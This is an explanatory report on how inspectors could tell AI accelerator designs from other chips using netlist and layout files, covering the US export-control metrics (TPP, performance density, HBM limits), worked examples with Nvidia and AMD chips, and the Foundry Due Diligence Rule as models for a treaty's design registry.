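# Telling AI accelerator designs from other chips using layout and netlist data

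## What a chip design file contains and what the reviewer must decide

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks, the large mathematical functions behind chatbots, image generators and most other modern AI. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. Developers train advanced AI systems on thousands of these chips at once, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would count, track or limit them. Such a rule works only if inspectors can tell which chips it covers.

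Before a factory can make a chip, the company behind the chip must send the factory files that specify the shape and position of every transistor and wire. A design registry would record which chip designs factories are allowed to make, and an inspecting body would hold the registry or have access to it. Such a registry is hypothetical, and none of the treaty proposals described below would create one. They track chips, clusters of chips and factories.

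### From code to masks

Engineers design a digital chip by writing code in a hardware description language (HDL), usually Verilog, SystemVerilog or VHDL. The code describes what the circuit stores and how the stored values change at each tick of the clock, a signal that keeps all the parts in step and switches a billion or more times a second in a fast chip. A reviewer who doesn't know the design learns most at this stage, because the code is divided into modules with names and comments. For example, a grid of multipliers may well be in a module called something like "mac_array", with a parameter that sets its size to 128 by 128. The intended clock rate is usually in a separate constraints file, which the reviewer would have to ask for. Names are weak evidence, though, because a designer can rename every module with a short script without changing the chip.

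A synthesis tool then translates the code into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and storage elements and the connections between them. This step removes comments and expands each arithmetic operation into many gates. A single multiplication sign in the code, for example, becomes 64 AND gates and 56 one-bit adders in the textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers, and real tools rearrange that circuit to save area or time. Storage elements often keep their names because engineers need them for debugging, but wires inside the arithmetic mostly get machine-generated numbers. Module boundaries survive if the designer told the tool to keep them. If the tool instead flattened the design, removing the boundaries to optimise across them, the reviewer has to find the multipliers by analysing how the gates connect. The clock target remains in the constraints file that accompanies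 the netlist.

Place-and-route software positions each gate and draws the wires in a stack of metal layers above the transistors. Its output is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually in the GDSII or OASIS file format. A layout file holds polygons, each with a layer number, in named groups that the file can repeat thousands of times without redrawing them. A reviewer can normally still read the names of the small library circuits, the outlines of large blocks and some text labels on the chip's external contacts, but most wire names are gone. Standard software can still rebuild a netlist from the drawing by tracing which pieces of metal touch. Designers routinely do this before manufacture, in a check called layout versus schematic, to confirm that the drawing matches the intended circuit. The layout doesn't include the clock target, and a reviewer needs the factory's data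 on how quickly its transistors switch to estimate how fast the circuit could run.

The last files are the mask data. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one printing step on the silicon. Engineers at the factory or a mask shop distort the shapes slightly so that they print correctly, add dummy metal to keep the surface flat, divide dense layers between several masks, and cut the polygons into simple pieces for the machine that writes the plates. Hardly any names or block boundaries remain after these changes, and the file for one mask shows only one slice of the chip. But mask data is only a step or two from the silicon, while HDL code is several translations away. A designer could submit innocent-looking HDL code for a chip that the factory never makes.

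### Ready-made blocks, dies and packages

Designers reuse most of the small parts of a chip. The most common are standard cells, which are finished drawings of single gates, storage elements and small adders. The factory or a specialist firm supplies them as a library, in one height or a few fixed heights, so that software can set them in rows. A reviewer who has the library can quickly turn a layout back into gates. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how analysts who start from photographs of a chip match image regions against pictures of known cells. If they do not know the manufacturing process, they may first have to assemble the cell library from the photographs.

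Memory blocks come from a separate tool, a memory compiler, which generates a dense, regular rectangle of storage for the width and depth the designer requests. Larger functions, such as processor cores and physical interfaces (PHYs, the circuits that send and receive signals at the edge of the chip), are often licensed from other companies. The seller may give the designer only an outline of the block and let the factory insert the full drawing at the end. The designer's own layout file then has empty rectangles where working circuits will go, so a registry's reviewer would need the merged version.

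The factory prints many copies of a layout on a disc of silicon and saws them apart. Each piece is a die. A package is the finished part that a customer can solder to a board, and it may join several dies. Some dies, called chiplets, are made only to be joined with others. AMD's MI300X accelerator combines eight computing dies with four dies for input, output and cache, surrounded by eight stacks of memory. A layout file describes one die, so a reviewer who looks at layouts one at a time could pass eight modest chiplets and miss the large accelerator they form. The registry therefore has to include the package drawing as well. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) similarly notes that advanced packaging may let firms get around export controls by grouping several chips made with older processes.

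### Why accelerators look the way they do

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by stored weights W and adds up the products, so output i is the sum over j of W(i,j) × x(j). It then applies a simple function to each output. When the computer handles many inputs together, x becomes a matrix and the multiply-and-add step becomes a multiplication of two matrices.

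Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes 4,096 examples, it needs 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiply-accumulate steps. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. The simple function afterwards is applied to only 4,096², or about 17 million, numbers. Training adds two more matrix multiplications of the same size for each layer, to work out how the weights should change.

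In this example the chip also uses each weight and each input 4,096 times. It is more efficient to fetch a number once and pass it along a grid of multiply-accumulate units, so accelerators contain large, repetitive arrays of these units. Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers, so the units can work on 16, 8 or even 4 bits and stay small. Blocks of on-chip memory beside the arrays hold the parts of the matrices currently being used.

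On-chip memory is far too small to hold a large model. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, while the memory on a die is measured in megabytes. Designers therefore put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor, which is stacked memory with a very wide connection. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so this model needs at least two chips, and large training runs need thousands. The chips have to exchange intermediate results continually, so they need fast links between them.

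Other chips contain some of these parts. Phone processors have small arithmetic arrays, and network switches have fast links. Manufacturers can also scale the parts separately, so a definition based on a single part would encourage manufacturers to shrink that part. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia reduced the link speed of its A800, a chip for the Chinese market, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second after the US controls of October 2022. When the rules changed again, it offered the H20, a modified H100 that had fewer cores but kept its HBM.

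### What the treaty proposals ask for

The preamble of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) refers in general terms to facilitating "the monitoring of advanced hardware". An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a more specific, hypothetical agreement. States would report the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of cutting-edge AI chips to an international organisation, and ensure that the chips have certain design features. A design file would be one way to check the reported specifications.

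The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work starts from the premise that governing AI internationally "requires some way to track these high-end chips". The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Each state would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days, giving the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections of the chips. The register would cover installed hardware and has no entry for chip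 designs.

The draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and says the term may also cover hardware that was built for something else but can be repurposed effectively. It leaves the exact definition to an annex that does not yet exist. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others. To avoid having to draw one, they measure a cluster's total capacity in H100-equivalents, which they also express in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing rate.

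That works for a data centre but less well for a factory, where somebody has to decide whether each product is an AI chip before it joins any cluster. Under the draft, monitoring begins at fabrication and follows AI chips until they are installed in a declared facility. The same article allows other advanced chips, meaning those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, to move between member states without restriction. An accelerator that passes for an ordinary processor would therefore leave the factory untracked.

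The commentary calls current AI chips "easily differentiated" from products such as smartphone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication components. But it also attributes the complexity of production monitoring to the difficulty of discerning a chip's function and capabilities from outward characteristics. Both statements can be true because the identifying parts are inside the package. Those parts also appear in the design files, which is the main argument for asking to see the files.

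Articles I to VII of the draft, which include the rules on chips, their production and their use, contain no duty to hand over design files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closest. It describes inspectors who evaluate chip designs and check random samples of fabricated chips to confirm that the chips contain the agreed security mechanisms, such as circuits that report a chip's location. It treats sorting accelerators from other chips as a separate matter and points to US export controls as the existing model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "chip registry" to mean a list of individual chips and their owners, rather than designs. It also suggests controls at fabrication plants to ensure that hardware "matches expected designs", which presupposes that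 someone other than the manufacturer knows those designs.

Secrecy is the obvious obstacle. Harack and colleagues expect leading designers and factories, and their home governments, to resist any scheme that exposes trade secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are a little more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They list ways to disclose designs in confidence, and observe that much leading AI chip technology has reportedly been stolen already, which may limit the extra harm from disclosure. Companies also already share design files with outside factories. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers read the 2023 US rules as an attempt to limit Chinese firms' ability to send advanced design files to factories abroad. Every company without its own factory has to share its files this way, and a registry would add another reader.

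### Three separate questions

Whether a chip counts as an AI accelerator depends as much on the definition as on the design file. "Designed primarily for AI" is a test of purpose, which a reviewer can infer only from how the designer allocated chip area. Whether the chip could be repurposed for AI is a test of capability, and it covers many more products. Most flagship accelerators should be easy to classify under either test. Graphics cards, scientific processors and large chips for phones or cars are harder because they contain the same parts in different proportions.

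The reviewer must estimate how much the chip can compute. The design fixes how many multiply-accumulate units a die holds and how many bits each one handles, but a clock rate on a data sheet is only the designer's claim. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might state false specifications. For an approximate check, they suggest comparing the new chip with known ones. For a precise check, inspectors would scan the chip to work out its operations per clock cycle and measure the clock rate separately, for instance from electromagnetic emissions. A reviewer with a trustworthy netlist could work out the operations per cycle without scanning the chip. The reviewer should estimate the full-die maximum, which is the highest TPP the die could reach with every arithmetic unit switched on at its highest workable clock rate, because a company can sell the same die with some of its units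 disabled.

**Is the chip made from this file?** Classification and counting describe the chip only if the factory worked from the file that was inspected. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into two comparisons, the manufactured layout against the claimed layout and the claimed layout against the netlist. For the first, inspectors would strip sample chips layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys the samples. They can do the second in software. Inspectors could also rerun the design tools from the original code, but the tools may give a different result each time, and running them on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about checking finished chips. They know of no non-destructive way to image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no way to prove that two chips are identical, so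 a sample that passes inspection doesn't prove that the rest of the batch would.

Much of this pessimism is about backdoors, which may need only a few gates. A registry concerned with computing rate has an easier task. An undeclared array large enough to matter would contain thousands of multipliers and take up a noticeable part of the die, so a fairly coarse comparison of the sampled chip with the registered layout should reveal it. Detection is harder when a small alteration multiplies what existing units can do, such as a slight change to each multiplier that lets it compute two 8-bit products instead of one 16-bit product.

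## Turning a design into a regulatory performance figure

An inspector who has counted a chip's multipliers still needs a formula that turns the count into a figure to compare with a legal limit. US export controls have the most developed formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, issued the first US rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in 2022. The rule added entry 3A090 to the list of goods that companies may need a licence to export. Whether a processor falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

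### Total processing performance

The text of the entry in the Federal Register (2025) gives this formula, to be summed over all the processing units on the chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry, by convention, counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so datasheets normally list 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the wider of the two numbers being multiplied. A unit that multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the running sum in 32 bits therefore counts as 8-bit, and one that multiplies a 16-bit input by a 4-bit weight counts as 16-bit.

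A reviewer with a netlist can write the same formula in terms of hardware:

TPP = 2 × N × f × b ÷ 10¹²

N is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip completes per clock cycle, f is the clock rate in cycles per second, and b is the bit length. A grid of 128 by 128 units, each finishing one 8-bit step per cycle at 1 gigahertz, has a TPP of 2 × 16,384 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ 10¹², or about 262. A chip would need 19 of these grids to reach 4,800, the main US threshold.

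Most accelerators handle several number formats, and the regulation uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The choice of format often makes no difference, because designers tend to double the rate each time they halve the width. The regulation gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. But multiplying by the bit length is a convention that doesn't match how circuit size grows. The textbook circuit for a 16-bit multiplication needs 256 AND gates, and the 8-bit circuit needs 64, so a designer who builds only narrow multipliers can fit more TPP into the same area.

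Datasheets often also give a higher rate for "sparse" matrices, which contain many zeros. Nvidia's recent chips can skip two weights in every group of four if those two are zero, which doubles the advertised rate. Only the rate for ordinary, dense matrices counts towards TPP, so a reviewer who copied the largest number from the datasheet would get double the correct TPP.

Under the regulation, MacTOPS should be the theoretical maximum rate, but exporters may assume that this is the highest figure in the manufacturer's product literature. The two figures can differ greatly if the manufacturer has switched off part of the die.

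### Performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes the full area of every logic die in the package that has non-planar transistors, whose current-carrying part stands up from the silicon surface. Factories moved to these transistors at about the 16-nanometre generation. Cache, control circuits and blank space on these dies count, as well as the arithmetic circuits. Memory dies and logic dies with older, flat transistors don't count, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap old silicon to the package.

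A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

These figures come from the January 2025 text. The entry changed again in November 2026, but the National Law Review (2026) summary of that rule mentions no change to the thresholds.

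The thresholds leave little room for a large chip with one die. Current lithography machines can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. A die of that size with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, which puts it in paragraph .b. A single non-planar die therefore needs a TPP below 2,400 to fall outside the entry. If its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400, it also needs a minimum area, which rises with TPP from 500 to 750 square millimetres. A die with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside the entry at any density. Ten uncontrolled chips with a TPP of 1,590 each would together equal the TPP of one H100, although the buyer would have to connect them.

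A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is also exempt from both paragraphs if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Above 4,800, the intended market doesn't affect the classification, so the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, is controlled.

### Two worked examples

Nvidia's datasheet for the A100, its main data-centre chip of 2020, lists 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, which is 4% above the main threshold. The die measures 826 square millimetres, so the performance density is 6.04 and the chip also meets the density test in paragraph .a. If Nvidia slowed the chip by 5%, it would drop into paragraph .b. It would have to run at less than half its speed to leave the entry completely.

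A reviewer can also calculate the datasheet figure from the hardware. Nvidia's white paper on the A100 describes 108 working cores, each of which completes 1,024 multiply-accumulate steps on 16-bit numbers per cycle, at 1.41 gigahertz. That makes 110,592 steps per cycle, or 312 trillion operations per second, counting each step as two operations. But the die has 128 cores, and Nvidia sells it with 20 of them switched off, partly to use dies with small manufacturing defects. With all 128 running at the same clock rate, the TPP would be about 5,900 and the density about 7.2. A reviewer who worked only from the design files would get these higher figures.

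The gap is much larger for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules. Its datasheet gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368. Its die is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.91. The chip is outside 3A090 by 32 points of TPP, or 1.3%. Raising its clock rate by 1.4% would bring its TPP to 2,400 and its density to 2.95, which would put it in paragraph .b. It would reach the density limit of 3.2 only at a TPP of about 2,600.

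Nvidia makes the H20 and the H100 from the same die design. The H100's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 15,800, which is almost seven times the H20's. An inspector therefore can't tell from the registered layout alone which of the two products the factory will sell.

The formula is also ambiguous when applied to the H20. Exporters are supposed to add up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, but the usual figures for Nvidia's chips count only the matrix units. The H20 also has general-purpose units, which Nvidia rates at 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Counting them would add 1,408 and bring the total to 3,776, well inside paragraph .b. The technical note doesn't specify whether to add units that cannot all run at full speed together. The US government evidently did not add them, since Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a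 licence until April 2025. A treaty would need to specify whether such units count.

### The link-speed test of 2022

The 2022 version of 3A090 already had the threshold of 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which was exactly the speed of the A100's links. The speed condition was reasonable because large training runs depend on fast links.

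Nvidia responded with two chips that had slower links and nearly the same arithmetic performance. The A800 kept the A100's TPP of 4,992. The H800 was a version of the H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its TPP was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence. Large-scale training was still possible with the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

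The 2022 test failed because a chip was controlled only if it met both the performance and link-speed conditions. A manufacturer could avoid the controls by reducing whichever feature its customers would miss least, and Nvidia reduced link speed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old subparagraphs with the present .a and .b. According to a lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the new rule dropped link speed, kept the existing performance threshold and added performance density. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself, so the A800 and H800 both became controlled.

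The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the threshold by using larger numbers of small data-centre chips. It works because small chips built for AI have a high TPP for their area. The Bureau expected manufacturers to aim just below the new limits too. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay below the density threshold but go against the rule's intent. Exporters may have to notify the government before shipping these chips, and the government may restrict them later.

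In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. TPP and performance density do not include either bandwidth.

### Limits on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already started to control memory separately. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM, on the grounds that advanced AI models need its capacity and bandwidth. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. To calculate this density, the exporter divides the memory's bandwidth by the area of the stack, or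 by the area of the package if the stack is inside one (Federal Register, 2024).

A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, transfers up to 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7. A typical graphics memory chip transfers 64 gigabytes per second in a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of less than 0.4. The limit separates the two types by a wide margin. It applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standards, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by changing a few details and renaming the product.

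But 3A090.c controls memory sold as a separate part. It doesn't cover a package that combines HBM with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing, so it had no effect on the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM. A reviewer can use the density limit in 3A090.c to decide whether the memory in a package is HBM, but would need another rule to decide what follows from that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) was the first of these rules to consider a processor's TPP and memory bandwidth together. It took effect in January 2026 and covers exports from the United States to China and Macau. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse a licence. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and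 the exporter meets a list of other conditions. A chip that reaches either limit still faces the presumption of refusal.

The rule names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's datasheet for the MI325X lists a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. The rule's TPP limit is less than half a percent above the MI325X's TPP. The Bureau seems to have set its limits to fit products that were already on sale.

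Its definitions are also more careful than those in earlier rules. Total memory bandwidth includes every memory chip the processor can reach, inside or outside the package. If the processor reaches some memory over its links to other devices, the exporter can count that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must count it as one or the other. Interconnect bandwidth is the total data rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except for connections to other chips in the same package.

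Applicants must report both figures, as well as the TPP, the amount of memory in the package and the power the chip draws at its highest TPP. An independent US laboratory then tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are at or below the stated figures. A design registry would want much the same facts about a finished product, and inspectors can use the power figure to notice a chip that does more arithmetic than reported.

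### Where each input comes from

The formulas look simple, but no single file holds all the inputs.

| Input | Main source | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of multiply-accumulate units | Netlist | The layout gives a rougher count from the size of the arrays |
| Steps per unit per clock cycle | Netlist | Any mode in which one unit handles two narrower products |
| Bit length | Netlist | Nothing, if the reviewer has found every format |
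| Number of units switched on | Product specification | The netlist gives only the maximum |
| Clock rate | Product specification | The netlist, layout and factory data together give an upper estimate |
| Number and type of dies | Package drawing | A design file for each die |
| Area of each die | Layout | Nothing |
| Planar or non-planar transistors | Layout | The factory's name for the process, as a check |
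| Memory bandwidth | Layout, for the width of the interfaces | The package drawing for the number of stacks, and the specification for the data rate |
| Area of a memory stack or its package | Package drawing | Nothing |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Layout, for the number of links | The specification for the speed of each link |
| Sale for data-centre use | Product specification and marketing | No design file can settle this |

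The clock rate is the hardest input to estimate. Timing software adds up the delays along each path through the gates and finds the slowest path. If that path takes half a nanosecond, the circuit can run at 2 gigahertz. The delay also depends on the supply voltage, the temperature and the quality of the individual die, and a company may choose a lower clock rate to save power. TPP is proportional to the clock rate, so a 10% error in the clock rate causes a 10% error in TPP.

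The H20's margin of 1.3% is much smaller than that. A reviewer with perfect design files could say that the die is far above the threshold if everything is switched on, but couldn't confirm that the product is just below it. Confirming that would require measuring finished chips and some assurance that the customer can't reactivate the disabled performance.

Design files are better for judging dies whose performance is far from a regulatory threshold. If a die's maximum with every unit switched on is 300, no plausible error in the clock estimate would raise it to 1,600. Such an error also wouldn't lower the figure for the full H100 die to near 4,800.

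### Should a treaty use these measures?

Companies already calculate TPP, which is the strongest reason to borrow it. Exporters have had to classify their chips by TPP since 2022, and a growing number of legal duties use the figure. The January 2026 rule limits the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau to half of what its US customers have received. According to the National Law Review, the November 2026 rule requires some exporters to report each product's TPP monthly, and limits the remote computing that a data centre may provide to certain foreign companies to 12 million aggregate TPP. These uses depend on TPP being a quantity that can be added across chips. Sixteen H100s, the cluster size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring, have a combined TPP of about 253,000.

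TPP can also be compared with a limit on training. The same draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and sixteen H100s at their peak 8-bit rate would take almost exactly a year to perform that many. Real training runs usually achieve less than half the peak rate, so the actual time would be longer, but the comparison requires only the TPP, the bit length and the running time.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a much poorer measure of how well a chip runs a finished model. To produce each new piece of text for a single user, a chip has to read almost all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it could produce at most 57 pieces of text per second. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second and could produce at most 48. The H20 is therefore faster at this task, although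 its TPP is about one-seventh of the H100's. The H100 regains the advantage when it serves many users at once, because it then uses each weight it reads in many multiplications. A treaty that covered only training could reasonably rely on TPP, but one that also covered the use of AI systems would also need to limit memory bandwidth.

Another objection is that the US definition changes often. After creating 3A090 in 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restructured it in 2023, added HBM in 2024 and added new presumptions for factories in January 2025. In April 2026 the Bureau postponed a deadline in one of the notes (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), and in November *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) revised the factory presumptions again. A treaty that referred to the US definition would let one government change everybody's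 obligations. However, most of these changes concerned licences and paperwork, and the figure of 4,800 and the basic idea of multiplying operations by bit length have remained since 2022.

A fixed threshold catches more ordinary products as chips improve, and states have responded to this before by changing both the formula and the threshold. In 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace their formula for computer performance. They moved from Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, to Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The United States adopted the new formula about four months later through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*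 (2006). After another agreement in 2011, the United States raised the level at which controls begin, as the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) records.

This precedent is encouraging, although Wassenaar decides by consensus and China is not a member. It suggests that a treaty should define the quantities in its main text and put the thresholds in an annex that a technical body can revise. The treaty could adopt the US rules on bit length, dense matrices and die area almost unchanged. It should replace the manufacturer's claimed rate with the full-die maximum, at least for the first classification, and drop the exemption based on marketing. Companies could then apply for a lower rating for products such as the H20 if they can show that the disabled units will stay disabled.

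The registry should store the inputs as well as the result. If it held only a TPP for each design and the parties later decided to weight 4-bit operations differently, inspectors would have to reopen every file. If it also held the number of units, formats, clock estimate, die areas and memory interfaces, they could recalculate the whole list in an afternoon.

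## Screening by process, area, transistor count and memory

A reviewer can establish four facts about a chip without examining its circuits: the manufacturing process, the area of each die, the approximate number of transistors in the package, and whether the package contains HBM. The factory knows the process and the area from its own work. Multiplying the area by the process's transistor density gives the approximate transistor count, and the package drawing shows any HBM. US export controls have used such facts since 2023 to catch customers who give factories false performance figures.

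### The warning sign at 50 billion transistors

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave factories a list of "red flags", or signs that an order might need a licence. Red Flag 19 covered any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whatever the customer said about its performance. It also covered computers and components containing such a chip. A factory that saw the flag had to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers didn't settle the matter, it was supposed to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

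Nvidia's A100, with 54 billion transistors and HBM, is just above the threshold. AMD's MI100, a data-centre accelerator from the same year, also has HBM but only about 26 billion transistors, so Red Flag 19 would not have flagged it. Its datasheet gives 184.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP about 2,950 and puts it under paragraph .b of 3A090.

In the preamble to its next rule, BIS (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the thresholds in 3A090, and that the red flag did not help factories check customers' claims about them. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, the only part the factory would see, and pay an outside packaging company (an OSAT) to build it into a larger product that exceeded the thresholds.

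### Why BIS chose not to rely on design files

BIS preferred metrics that a company can verify because it doubted that a factory could work out a chip's performance from the design file. Contracts may forbid the factory from analysing a customer's confidential files, and BIS considered it "challenging" to assess performance from a design file even when the factory may look. The factory knows the process immediately, and it can establish the transistor count by talking to the packaging company.

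A design registry could avoid the contract problem if a treaty required designers to consent to inspection. The technical problem would remain, and BIS did not explain it in detail, but the clock rate and the disabled units are probably part of it. The same rule does let companies use the layout file to count transistors, which is much easier than estimating performance.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

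The new rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. The industry calls it the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It followed an order in which the Chinese designer Sophgo obtained dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, that ended up in Huawei's accelerators. Under the rule, BIS no longer waits for a warning sign. It presumes that an advanced chip is controlled until somebody it trusts shows otherwise. A factory or packaging company that wants to export a chip works through these steps:

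1. It checks the process. The presumption covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below, or with non-planar transistors. The company must treat such a chip as if it met paragraph 3A090.a and were designed or marketed for data centres. The exemption for products sold to other markets therefore gives no easy way out.
2. It checks the designer. The presumption falls away if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer counts as "authorized".
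3. If the designer is neither, the company checks who packages the chip. That must be the factory itself, working outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, or an OSAT that BIS has approved.
4. The packager works out the transistor count of the finished package and checks for HBM. If the package is within the limits, the packager signs a statement to that effect, and the presumption falls away.

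If nobody can confirm the count, the presumption still applies, and the factory needs a licence wherever the rules require one for a chip in 3A090.a. A chip that is not covered by the presumption is still subject to the ordinary TPP and performance density thresholds. The packager's statement only makes the customer's performance figures more credible.

BIS published its first lists of approved companies with the rule, naming 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. It will not approve any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, because such a company might be pressured to give factories false information. The US government accepts an approved designer's own attestation of its chip's TPP and performance density.

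Authorized designers were meant to be a temporary category. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and must not be located or have an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They also agree to supply information to the factory, which passes it on to BIS every quarter. These reports include the designer's name, the product names, the quantities sold and, if known, the model numbers. An attached questionnaire about the customer covers matters such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The reports are a kind of small registry of suspected AI chips, but their listed contents do not include a layout or netlist.

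### How the limits combine

Summaries differ on how the rule combines its transistor limits with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule sets two tests, joined by "or". The first is a count "below 30 billion transistors", with no condition about memory. The second requires both that the package "does not contain high-bandwidth memory" and that its transistor count is below a higher limit, which rises over time.

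| Date of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

HBM therefore made no difference in the first two years. A package with 29 billion transistors could pass even with six stacks of HBM, while one with 31 billion could not pass even without HBM. The gap in 2028 looks like an oversight, since BIS is very unlikely to have intended the limit to fall back to 30 billion for one year.

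The sentence in the regulatory text that creates the presumption has a more serious drafting error. It applies the presumption to packages whose count "is below 30 billion transistors", which is the reverse of what BIS intended. The preamble refers to counts "exceeding the applicable number of transistors", and only that reading fits the rest of the rule. A treaty annex should state the test as a formula or a table.

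### Was the rule in force?

The authorized category was due to narrow on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would keep the status only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected 20 more designers to be approved as a result.

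A larger doubt about the foundry rule arose in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, which the Biden administration had also announced a few days before it left office, required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to any country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a think tank analysis, describes the two rules as working in tandem. The foundry rule placed a suspect chip in 3A090.a, and the diffusion rule supplied the worldwide licence requirement for chips in that paragraph. After the BIS announcement, a factory could argue that it was free to send suspect dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the checks.

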